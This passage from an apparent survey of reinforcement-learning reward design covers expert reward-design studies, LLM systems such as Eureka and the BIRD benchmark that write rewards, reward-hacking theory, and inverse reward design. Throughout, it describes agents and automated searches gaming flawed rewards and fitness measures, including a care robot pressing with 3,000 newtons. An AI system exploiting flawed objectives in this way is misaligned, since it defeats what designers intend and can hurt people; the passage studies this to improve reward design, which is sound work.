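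- One drink: 0.3

The successful trip takes 29 steps and earns 2.65, while drinking for 29 steps earns 8.7. To make the trip worthwhile, the agent would have to eat for about 18 steps before it got thirsty, twice the average. About 61 percent of the time, the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back without eating. But under the true objective, the successful trip earns 10 and drinking earns nothing.

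P25 had judged how good or bad each state was on its own, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time. The reward for being hungry but not thirsty was 0.3, less than a third of the reward for the best state. But the agent can collect 0.3 at every step by staying at the water, whereas if it goes to eat, it has to walk back thirsty after every meal.

Changing the 0.3 to 0 would not have been enough. The agent would still lose 9 on the walk back, so the lucky trip would earn −0.35, less than the 0 it would earn by staying at the water. Another participant, P5, pointed to this problem, saying that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too high because the agent would incur it all the way back to the water.

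P23's reward shows why a reward can be valid in one layout but not in another. Each step of eating earns 0.5 more than drinking, so nine steps gain 4.5. Each step of the walk back earns 0.55 less than drinking. If the food is three steps away, the walk back loses 1.65 and the trip is worthwhile, but if it is nine steps away, the walk loses 4.95 and the agent does better to stay at the water.

Of the 30 participants, 83 percent rated states in this way at some point, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up. One of those who did, P23, even warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. Yet P23's own reward gave 0.5 for exactly that state, so understanding the problem is evidently not enough to avoid it without adding up the rewards.

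Knox recommends rewards whose return has a plain meaning. If an agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, the return is the negative of the time taken. A designer can then ask whether time is what matters, which is easier than judging whether 0.3 is the right reward for a state.

### Ending the episode to stop the losses

Every episode of Hungry Thirsty lasts 200 steps, so a participant could have added the same amount to all four rewards without changing which policy was best, because every policy's return would have risen equally. If an agent can end an episode early, however, whether the rewards are above or below zero affects whether it tries to keep going or to stop.

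The agent in Irpan's secondhand story, which learned to leave a room and finish with zero reward, fits this pattern. Each penalty inside the room may have been reasonable on its own, but together they gave the agent a negative total reward for staying.

Suppose an agent loses 0.5 at every step and gains 10 for reaching a target. A skilled agent reaches it in 15 steps and earns 2.5. A beginner needs 60 steps and earns −20, but it can end the episode by walking out of bounds after three steps and earn −1.5. Training will therefore teach the beginner to leave long before it is skilled enough to benefit from staying.

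If the designer adds 0.6 to the reward for every step, the agent has the opposite problem. It now gains 0.1 per step, so its best policy is to avoid the target. Wandering until the 200-step time limit earns 20, while reaching the target in 15 steps earns only 11.5.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports both effects in experiments where the reward measured how closely an agent imitated demonstrations. When the rewards were always positive, agents in every test environment let episodes run to the time limit and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well in environments where only success could end an episode early. In one environment where episodes could also end early in other ways, negative rewards led to shorter episodes but a lower success rate than rewards designed to favour neither stopping nor continuing.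 *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) derives the same pattern mathematically for an idealised agent.

Designers usually respond with a penalty for ending an episode early or a bonus for every step the agent survives, according to *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019). Both add another number to tune. In the example above, a penalty of 50 for leaving the room would keep the beginner inside without giving it a reason to avoid the target, but a survival bonus of 0.6 would not.

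### Twenty-five ways to weight a pouring reward

Even when a designer includes the right terms, the weights can have unpredictable effects. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, van Buuren (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of PPO Cost Functions on Skill Mutation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pour liquid from a glass into a container on a scale. The reward was

R = e^(−T/wₜ) × wₛ × S − wₑ × E

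where T is the time taken, S measures the liquid that reaches the container and E is the effort of the joints. The weight wₛ stayed fixed. A small wₜ makes slowness costly. If T is in seconds, a five-second pour keeps 82 percent of its reward for accuracy when wₜ is 25, but less than 1 percent when wₜ is 1.

Van Buuren started from weights that produced a good pour, then tried five values of wₜ with five values of wₑ, training three policies for each of the 25 combinations. With 16 of the combinations the arm completed the task, with five it learned nothing useful, and with four it learned a different behaviour. Sometimes it shook the glass as it poured, or poured along the rim of the container. One policy spread the liquid over a wide area.

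The results for a wₜ of 25, the original value, show how irregular the effects were.

| Effort weight wₑ | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fast pouring |
| 0.15 | Nothing useful |
| 0.30 (original) | Pouring at normal speed |
| 0.45 | Pouring at normal speed, with shaking |
| 0.60 | Nothing useful |

Training worked when the effort penalty was removed altogether, but failed when its original weight was halved. A designer who saw only the failure might have concluded that the arm needed a higher penalty. Someone who adjusts one weight at a time and keeps only the changes that help could easily miss that removing the penalty works.

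Three policies per combination are too few to rule out bad luck in training, and van Buuren classified the behaviours by eye. The smallest step in wₑ was half its original value, so the changes were not tiny. Van Buuren wanted variety and welcomed the odd behaviours as possible new skills, but a designer who wants a full container would consider them failures.

Trial and error can also go on for a long time when the reward is not the main problem. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tried to teach a simulated humanoid to stand on one leg by rewarding it for following a handwritten sequence of poses. Bora made seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each improved the quantity it targeted, but the humanoid never stood on one leg. The pose it was supposed to copy put its centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so no reward for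 copying that pose could have kept it from falling over. Bora had to correct the pose, mainly by leaning the supporting leg about 20 degrees.

In the same project, Bora removed a penalty for twisting the waist. The robot then walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step. It earned a higher reward than it did under the later, corrected policy, and it fell less often, in 2.8 percent of cases compared with 5.3 percent. A designer who compared only these statistics would have kept the faulty reward.

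### What the evidence can and cannot support

Booth and colleagues' study of how experts design rewards is the most detailed, but it covers only one task on a small grid. Of the 30 participants, 29 were students, seven of them undergraduates. They had one hour, while a robotics team may spend weeks on a reward and watch hundreds of videos. The task needed no shaping, so the study cannot show how trial and error performs where it is needed. It also had no comparison group that designed rewards another way.

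Two smaller studies suggest that having only an hour does not fully explain the difficulty. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) used a similar grid and asked 11 practitioners only to choose the better of two finished rewards. Without help, they chose correctly 65 percent of the time, and 55 percent of them did no better than chance.

The other study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Five of them worked without a score for how well their reward matched an expert's preferences. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, yet agents trained with their final rewards landed on the pad only 20 percent of the time. The published mean and standard error imply that one of the five rewards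 worked almost every time and the other four almost never, so one more successful reward would have doubled the average. Participants also could not train an agent between adjustments, so they lacked the feedback that normally makes trial and error useful.

The case for trial and error is that nobody has shown a reliable way to write a correct reward on the first attempt. In slides on reward design, Knox writes, "There are no best practices!" and then sketches a possible procedure that lets the designer return to an earlier step at any point. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes a guided process for turning a task description into a set of weights, and presents it as a foundation for further work. Popov and colleagues found the overturned brick, the poor grip and the missing stack only by training agents and observing their behaviour.

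Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for two purposes. Designers may tune a shaping reward that they keep separate from the true objective, because it only helps the agent learn. They may also revise the objective itself if a policy's behaviour makes them realise they want something different. Knox and colleagues object to changing it just because an algorithm had trouble with it. Booth and colleagues similarly advise writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once to help the agent learn.

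In Hungry Thirsty, P20 could have kept [0, 0, 1, 1] as a fixed measure and compared every later reward against it. Testing both rewards with DDQN would then have revealed the drop from 138,092 to 1,031. On a real robot, the fixed measure may be only a count of successful attempts, but the designer can still use it to compare results when the reward changes.

Faster training shortens each round of trial and error. Seo and colleagues' algorithm learned a range of humanoid tasks in under three hours on one graphics processor, and they say its speed helped them retune the walking reward quickly. Some researchers now have language models revise the reward. Neither faster training nor automated revision helps if the designer tests every version in the same easy layout.

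## Language models that write and revise reward functions

Since 2023, several research teams have used large language models to write and revise reward functions, while a program trains and scores the policies. The best-known system is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The BIRD benchmark, published in October 2026, compares Eureka with later systems and tests whether robots with high scores do what people wanted.

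### One round with eight rewards

Eureka starts from a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the agent observes. A language model (originally OpenAI's GPT-4) uses these to write several reward functions in Python. Eureka trains a policy on each one with the same algorithm and settings, then scores the policies with a *fitness function*, a separate measure of success at the task. It keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest and asks the model to improve it. In the original experiments, a run had five rounds with 16 reward functions each.

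*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the paper that introduces BIRD, shows one round of an actual Eureka run. In the task, taken from the Meta-World benchmark, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed an automatic check for errors, and Eureka trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best reward produced a policy that succeeded 89 percent of the time and the worst produced one that never succeeded, so a designer who had asked the model for a single reward could have received either.

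Eureka kept A and discarded the other seven. It then gave the model a record of how A's components (*reach*, *press* and *center*) had changed during training, and the model used this record to write a revised reward.

### Revising a reward from training statistics

A low score doesn't show which part of a reward to change, so Eureka records the value of each component at regular points during training and gives the model these values with general advice on interpreting them. The advice is to rewrite the whole reward if the policy almost never succeeds, and to shrink any component that is much larger than the others. If a component hardly changes, the training algorithm is failing to improve it, and the advice is to rescale, rewrite or remove it.

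In an example from Ma and colleagues, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. The reward was e^speed + e^height, with height measured at the torso. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. In its revision, the model divided speed by 5 and height by 10 before taking the exponentials, and added a penalty for effort. At the same speed and height, the two terms would now be about 2.9 and 1.1, so the speed term no longer dominated the reward. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. On the nine tasks where the team tested Eureka without these statistics on individual reward terms, the average score was 28.6 percent lower.

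Statistics cannot show a fault that neither the reward nor the score measures, so the team let a person describe such faults in words. In one series of revisions, the humanoid first moved in forward squat jumps. When the person asked for running, the model added a reward for alternating leg movements, and the humanoid waddled like a duck with its torso very low. The next reward made it hop on one foot. When the model revised the reward to correct the hopping, it left out an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask the model to restore it.

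The printed code suggests why the reward for alternating legs did not prevent hopping. That reward depends on the difference between two joint positions at a single moment, so the robot can earn it by holding the joints in different positions without alternating them. The team later asked 20 people to compare the final policy, shaped by human comments, with the best one from the automatic version of Eureka. A large majority preferred the final policy, although it ran slightly slower.

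### Eureka against human experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' designers on 24 tasks. The average improvement was 52 percent after the team limited the influence of extreme results. This was striking because it was unclear in 2023 whether language models could help robots learn fine movements.

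Engineers had tuned the training settings to suit the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka had the advantage of trying up to 400 rewards per task over five runs, and it chose among them with the same measure that the team used for the final comparison.

That measure was sometimes crude. In one task, two robot hands had to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. An attempt counted as a success if the kettle's spout came within 0.05 units of the bucket, whether or not any water came out. The hands succeeded in 11 percent of attempts with the human reward and 91 percent with Eureka's first revision of it. The revision therefore made them much better at getting the spout to the bucket, but these rates do not show whether they could pour.

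### Six methods under the same conditions

Later systems each changed part of the loop. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RF-Agent* that earlier methods make poor use of past results, and they organise the search as a tree of reward functions. The published results are hard to compare because each team used its own language model, tasks and training procedure.

BIRD represents 14 published methods as different settings of one program. The researchers compared six of these methods on 21 simulated tasks and used Claude Opus 5 to write all the reward functions.

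| Method | How it arrives at the next reward |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the reward with the highest score |
| RF-Agent | Searches a tree of earlier rewards |
| REvolve | Alters and combines rewards from several separate populations |
| R* | Swaps components between rewards and readjusts their numbers |
| CARD | Revises a single reward, and can reject it before training |
| RDA | Revises the reward whose policy looked best to a vision-language model |

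Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and did worse than RDA on the fourth. No other method consistently beat the rest.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA or CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation with the program
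- summarising the feedback
- using task success as the fitness score
- testing each policy as it was when it earned the most under its own reward, which may be before the end of training.

Feedback on individual components was not among the four, although removing it had lowered Eureka's score by more than a quarter in 2023. The newer language model or the different tasks may explain the discrepancy.

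Starting from RDA, the team then tried 24 combinations of settings on four Meta-World tasks and arrived at ERA-U, which chooses rewards by a vision-language model's judgement, without using the benchmark's score. A variant, ERA-S, chooses them by the reference reward instead. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and the order was the same when the team left out the tasks used in development.

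Some of the 24 combinations included a check that a new reward scored an expert demonstration higher than random movements. The check rejected none of about 600 rewards, so the team dropped it. The model evidently seldom wrote a reward that failed this basic comparison on these tasks.

### Why further rounds add little

The gains in BIRD shrank with each round. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights instead of changing the structure. If the first reward for pressing a button lacks an important term, adjusting the weights of the existing terms will not add it.

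As further evidence, they measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward, which the model never saw. Their measure ignores differences due only to potential-based shaping, and is 0 for rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, the distance was about 0.2 for three of the four methods, and further rounds did not reduce it. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten.

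This supports the researchers' explanation only indirectly, because two very different rewards can be equally far from the reference. The distance also had almost no correlation with how well the policies performed, so a reward does not have to resemble the reference to train a good policy.

Feedback still matters on harder tasks. In a separate experiment with Eureka, the team compared writing 16 rewards in one round with spreading them over several rounds. The number of rounds made little difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks, but a single round did worst on three harder ones (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object).

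### High scores for hopping and rocking

Two of the paper's authors watched 257 video clips of trained policies to find out what high scores meant. They rated whether each robot had completed its task and, for most clips, whether it had moved naturally. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip.

The clearest failures came from HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl. The benchmark's reference reward multiplies terms for posture, forward speed and low effort, but none specifies how the limbs should move. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward. The raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine, with the limbs flailing.

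On HumanoidBench, the raters gave the lowest mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings. The study shows that movement can score highly on the reference reward even when raters do not accept it as walking or crawling. Because the raters found nearly all the movement unnatural, the study does not show that a higher score makes movement stranger.

The researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the nine learned policies. Because neither involved learning, the fault lies in the scoring formula. Rocking may work for the same reason that circling worked for the bicycle, if the forward half of each movement earns reward and the backward half loses little, but the researchers do not trace the cause in the paper.

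The next table compares the raters' marks for completion with the benchmarks' own scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations have different causes. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave lower ratings than the score because they did not consider the movements to be walking or crawling. On Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, the raters gave higher ratings than the score because the camera was often too far away to show whether the robot's tool was touching the person. A low correlation can mean that the score is wrong or that raters cannot see what they need to judge.

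These figures are tentative because there were only two raters, both authors. The 95 percent interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76. On the clips that both people rated, they agreed well about completion (correlation 0.83) but less well about naturalness (0.54). A wider group might disagree with them about which movements are odd, but would probably still judge a humanoid hopping backwards to be odd.

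### A scratch with 3,000 newtons

In one task from *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm has to scratch an itch on a person's arm, with a target force of 3 newtons (N) and a target speed of 0.1 metres per second. One policy in the BIRD study earned at least 75 percent of the reference reward, yet at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 N, which is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

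The published formula shows how this could happen. Part of the reward is for scratching, and it is proportional to

(f/3) × e^(−f/3)

where f is the force in newtons. This expression is highest at exactly 3 N.

| Force | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0 N | 0% |
| 3 N | 100% |
| 6 N | 74% |
| 15 N | 9% |
| 30 N | 0.1% |
| 3,000 N | 0% |

The expression is never negative, so crushing the arm earns no less than failing to touch it. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot can earn the full reward again as soon as it eases off, so one step at 3,000 N reduces the return very little.

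Assistax also has a separate reward for respecting the person's preferences, and the policy scored poorly on it. By default, this reward is highest for forces between 1.5 and 3.5 N and falls towards zero outside that range. It would have favoured a gentle scratch, but it doesn't go negative for excessive force either, so a robot trained on it would still have no incentive to miss the arm rather than crush it.

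### Letting people choose the winner

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object in *REvolve* to Eureka's need for a fitness function, arguing that someone who can write a good measure of driving could probably write a good reward for it too. Their method replaces the fitness function with human judgements. People watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one. An Elo system, as used in chess, converts their choices into a score for each reward. The viewers also tick boxes for what was good or bad about the behaviour, and GPT-4 uses this feedback to revise the reward.

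In REvolve, people choose between reward functions written as readable code, so an engineer can check them for a wrong reference point or a missing penalty. The experiment that produced the hovering gripper trained a reward model instead.

REvolve also keeps rewards that are not the best so far. It divides rewards among several populations, and a new reward can join a population if it scores at least as well as that population's average. GPT-4 creates new rewards by changing one component of an existing reward or combining components from two. Each round had 16 rewards, and ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs of videos.

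A new group of people then compared the best policies from each method. In simulated driving, a human driver had an Elo rating of 1586, REvolve 1575, an automatic version of REvolve with a handwritten fitness function 1529, and an expert's reward 1397. These ratings imply that people would prefer REvolve to the expert's reward about 74 percent of the time, but to its automatic version only about 57 percent of the time. For a running humanoid and a hand opening a door, people would prefer REvolve to the automatic version about 60 percent of the time. Human judgement helped modestly, though limited resources meant the team could run each experiment only twice.

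The version of REvolve that ranked highly in BIRD was the automatic one, so its ranking doesn't show whether human preferences are useful. *Text2Reward* (2023) also uses human feedback, but in the form of comments instead of choices. A person watches the robot and describes what should change, and the language model rewrites the code.

People judging videos can reject a backward hop that a speed formula would reward. They are less likely to notice a force of 3,000 N, because the simulated arm shows no damage.

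### Which faults the loop removes

Automation removes some of the faults of trial and error. In Booth and colleagues' study, many experts had tried a reward that worked better, with at least one algorithm, than the one they submitted. Eureka scores every reward with the same measure and returns the best. A faulty shaping reward also does less damage if the fitness function is sound. If Eureka had written the reward that rewarded the Lego arm for turning its brick over, the policy would have stacked no bricks and scored zero, so Eureka would have ranked that reward below any that led to a stack.

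Eureka's loop does not prevent reward overfitting and may encourage it. Eureka selects rewards by how well they work with one algorithm at fixed settings, and the training statistics help the language model fit the rewards to that algorithm. Ma and colleagues used a single algorithm for nearly all their experiments, so they could not tell how well the rewards would work with another.

The most serious problem is a flaw in the fitness function. Training optimizes a policy for a given reward function, and the outer loop selects the reward function whose policy scores highest on the fitness function. The fitness function thus becomes the proxy for what the designer wants, and the search favours reward functions whose policies exploit any flaw in it. A person trying four reward functions in an hour might notice that the robot looks wrong, but a program can try 40 in that time and select the one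 that best exploits the flaw.

Results from Hazra and colleagues show how large such a gap can be. They trained a new driving policy with REvolve's best reward in an environment with heavier traffic. The policy's episodes lasted 135 steps on average, while a human driver completed all 1,000. Yet the handwritten fitness function gave the policy 0.68 and the human 0.75. A search guided by that function alone would have only weakly favoured policies that lasted longer.

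A search can also discard safety terms. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that a robot can often score higher in simulation by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so selecting rewards by score favours those that don't penalise such behaviour. They therefore instructed the model to include terms for safe, smooth movement. With this instruction and automatically chosen variations in the simulated physics, a real four-legged robot walked 34 percent faster than with a human-designed setup. But the program still selected rewards by task score, so the safety terms depended on the instruction.

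The BIRD researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as these methods improve, unless natural movement becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They have not tested this. People still had to find basic errors in their study, including inaccurate task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome from the vision-language model.

Some of these errors are easy to find before a search begins. Finding the backward hop and the rocking required no training, only writing down a behaviour that should score badly and checking whether it did. Knox and colleagues did much the same when they compared a crash with a parked car. Testing the scratching reward with a force of 3,000 N would have revealed its error too.

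## Methods that treat the written reward as uncertain

Testing a reward on behaviours that should score badly, such as a scratch with 3,000 newtons, finds only the faults that someone thinks to test for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that almost every useful proxy ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true objective. Other researchers have developed methods that treat the written reward as fallible evidence of what the designer wants.

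### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the true one, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The rewards are *unhackable* if the set of policies under consideration contains no such pair.

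Some proxies are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A *trivial* reward gives every policy the same return, so it never reverses another reward's ranking of two policies, but an agent learns nothing from it. An *equivalent* reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Adding potential-based shaping to the true reward produces one.

A less obvious case is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, but the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the designer rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. A policy with a higher proxy return then cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, and the kitchen can offset at most one room, so the owner is no worse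 off.

That holds only if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. We can compare two policies for a robot that can also act at random.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic, nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy favours the first policy by a tenth of a room, while the owner loses almost a whole room by it.

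The theorem generalises this example. If the set of policies includes all *stochastic* policies (those that may choose actions at random), any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. The proof uses counts of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. One can therefore picture every policy as a point on a map and every reward as a slope that rises steadily in one direction. Unless two slopes rise in the same direction, one rises and the other falls along some direction. A small step that way leads to a second policy, and the two rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders. Such a step is always possible with stochastic policies, because their probabilities can change by any small amount.

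Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, does not help, because both sets still contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

Skalse and colleagues proved, however, that if the set of policies is finite, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point it ranks them equally, and a tie does not count as a contradiction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a minor oversight in this theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line.

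For a finite set of policies, a safe proxy is guaranteed to exist, but the one a designer writes may still be unsafe. The attic-only reward, for example, is hackable even though the robot has only eight deterministic policies. The guarantee is also of limited use in deep reinforcement learning, where training adjusts network weights continuously and many algorithms train stochastic policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a much narrower guarantee, which covers only a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward.

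The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either of them. They note that a dishwashing reward would undervalue a policy that solves climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy. Their theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles vary continuously. It shows that designers cannot expect a proxy to be safe under unlimited optimisation, but does not establish how often hacking will occur. They recommend limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a trained policy before deploying it.

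*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar limit for simulators. If a simulator differs from reality in a way that affects how policies rank, it will put some pair of stochastic policies in the wrong order, even with a perfect reward. This is the mathematical counterpart of a loophole such as box riding. The paper also bounds how large these contradictions can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than one percentage point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10 and the bound is about 0.8. With a factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and the bound is about 50. Small errors in the physics can matter far more when the agent plans further ahead.

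### Inferring what the designer meant

A designer usually has particular situations in mind when writing a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this to work out how far an agent should trust each part of the reward in a new situation. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay on dirt paths where possible. She expects dirt and grass, and writes a reward for those. The robot later meets lava, which the reward does not penalise, and drives through it.

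The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let w̃ be the written reward, expressed as a list of weights for features such as steps on grass. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature that an agent following w̃ would collect in training. If the true weights are w, the true return of that behaviour is w·φ̃, which means each weight times its feature, added up. The *likelihood*, or probability that the designer writes w̃ when the true weights are w, is

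P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. If β is 0, all rewards are equally likely, and if it is large, the designer nearly always writes one of the best. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability of each possible true reward after seeing the written one:

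P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the probability before seeing it.

The formula treats grass and lava differently. Suppose the trained robot reaches the target over eight squares of dirt and no grass, although a shorter route crosses the grass. True rewards that favour grass become unlikely, because a competent designer with that aim would have written a different reward. But no route in training includes lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in w·φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The posterior for the lava weight therefore equals the prior, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of 0.

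The agent also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose each step earns a reward of −1, and the extra reward for a square of lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. One route takes six steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes ten steps on dirt.

| Route | Average return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −6 | −26 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 |

Maximising the average reward over the posterior sends the robot across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of rewards from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case, here the detour. They take the worst case separately at every step, which is more cautious than taking it once for the whole route but worked more reliably, because the sample then needs only one reward that penalises any given kind of terrain.

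The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while 5 percent of each test map was lava. In one version, the agent had a separate feature for lava. In another, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. An agent that took the reward literally could mistake lava for the target and head for it, while the cautious agent preferred squares on which both sensors agreed. In these two simple versions, the method reliably reduced the number of runs that touched lava.

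The harder versions had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. When the team fitted the proxy directly to these numbers, the cautious agent still avoided lava. When a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, all the agents did worse, because the program often mistook lava for the target. The team generated the proxies itself, without human designers.

The method in *Inverse Reward Design* requires a lot of computation. Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean solving the planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. The paper approximated it with a sample of rewards, or by treating the written reward as if it were a set of demonstrations. Both approximations still require planning, which limited the experiments to small grids. The method also needs a list of features from which it can build the true reward. If the agent saw terrain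 only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wanted.

The method also models the designer optimistically. It treats mistakes as random, but many of the experts who worked on Hungry Thirsty made the same systematic mistake of rating states one by one. Their rewards were wrong even in the environment they were designing for, and in that case the method draws the wrong conclusion. For example, the CoastRunners score made the boat circle during training, so the posterior would favour true rewards under which circling is good.

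Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that caution also has a drawback, because an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect that asking the designer about unfamiliar cases will be important. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also accounts for many possible rewards, but during training. It trains a policy against the whole set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

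Inverse reward design addresses a wrong optimum if that optimum appears only after the agent leaves the training environment. It can also steer an agent away from a loophole if the features show that something is new, as with the two sensors. It does not address the remaining cause of unwanted behaviour, in which the agent is stuck in a local optimum.

### Scoring a reward before training

A designer can also check a written reward against a person's judgement without training an agent. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025, measures how closely a reward's ranking of whole trajectories matches a person's. A trajectory is the full record of one run. The coefficient is a form of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, so it also runs from −1 to 1:

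σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Their worked example ranks four ways a car trip could go. One of them is a gamble, with a 90 percent chance of a safe trip and a 10 percent chance of a crash.

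| Outcome | Return | Reward's rank | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four outcomes form six pairs. The person's ranking and the reward's ranking differ only on the gamble and staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A crash penalty above 90 would correct this order and raise the coefficient to 1. But a person would probably also rather stay parked than accept a 1 percent chance of a crash, and the penalty would have to exceed 990 to match that preference. A coefficient of 1 therefore shows agreement only on the outcomes included in the comparison.

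The coefficient does not change when a designer multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds potential-based shaping, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Computing it involves no training, so it does not depend on a particular learning algorithm. Tuning a reward to raise the coefficient thus avoids one source of reward overfitting.

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between finished rewards for Hungry Thirsty, with three levels of help. All of them could see an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories.

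| Information about the two rewards | Chose the better reward | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Numbers and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Numbers, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements in both columns were statistically significant. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but that difference was not significant, and the times exclude ranking the trajectories. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true objective, so it contained no human errors. The study shows that practitioners benefit from a good score, but it did not test whether a real expert's ranking would produce one.

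The human judgements in Muslimani and colleagues' 2026 lunar lander study came from one of the researchers, who compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye. All 11 participants saw 15 of the pairs and the return their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with these six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in an average of 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.042), and each average has a standard error of nearly 20 percentage points.

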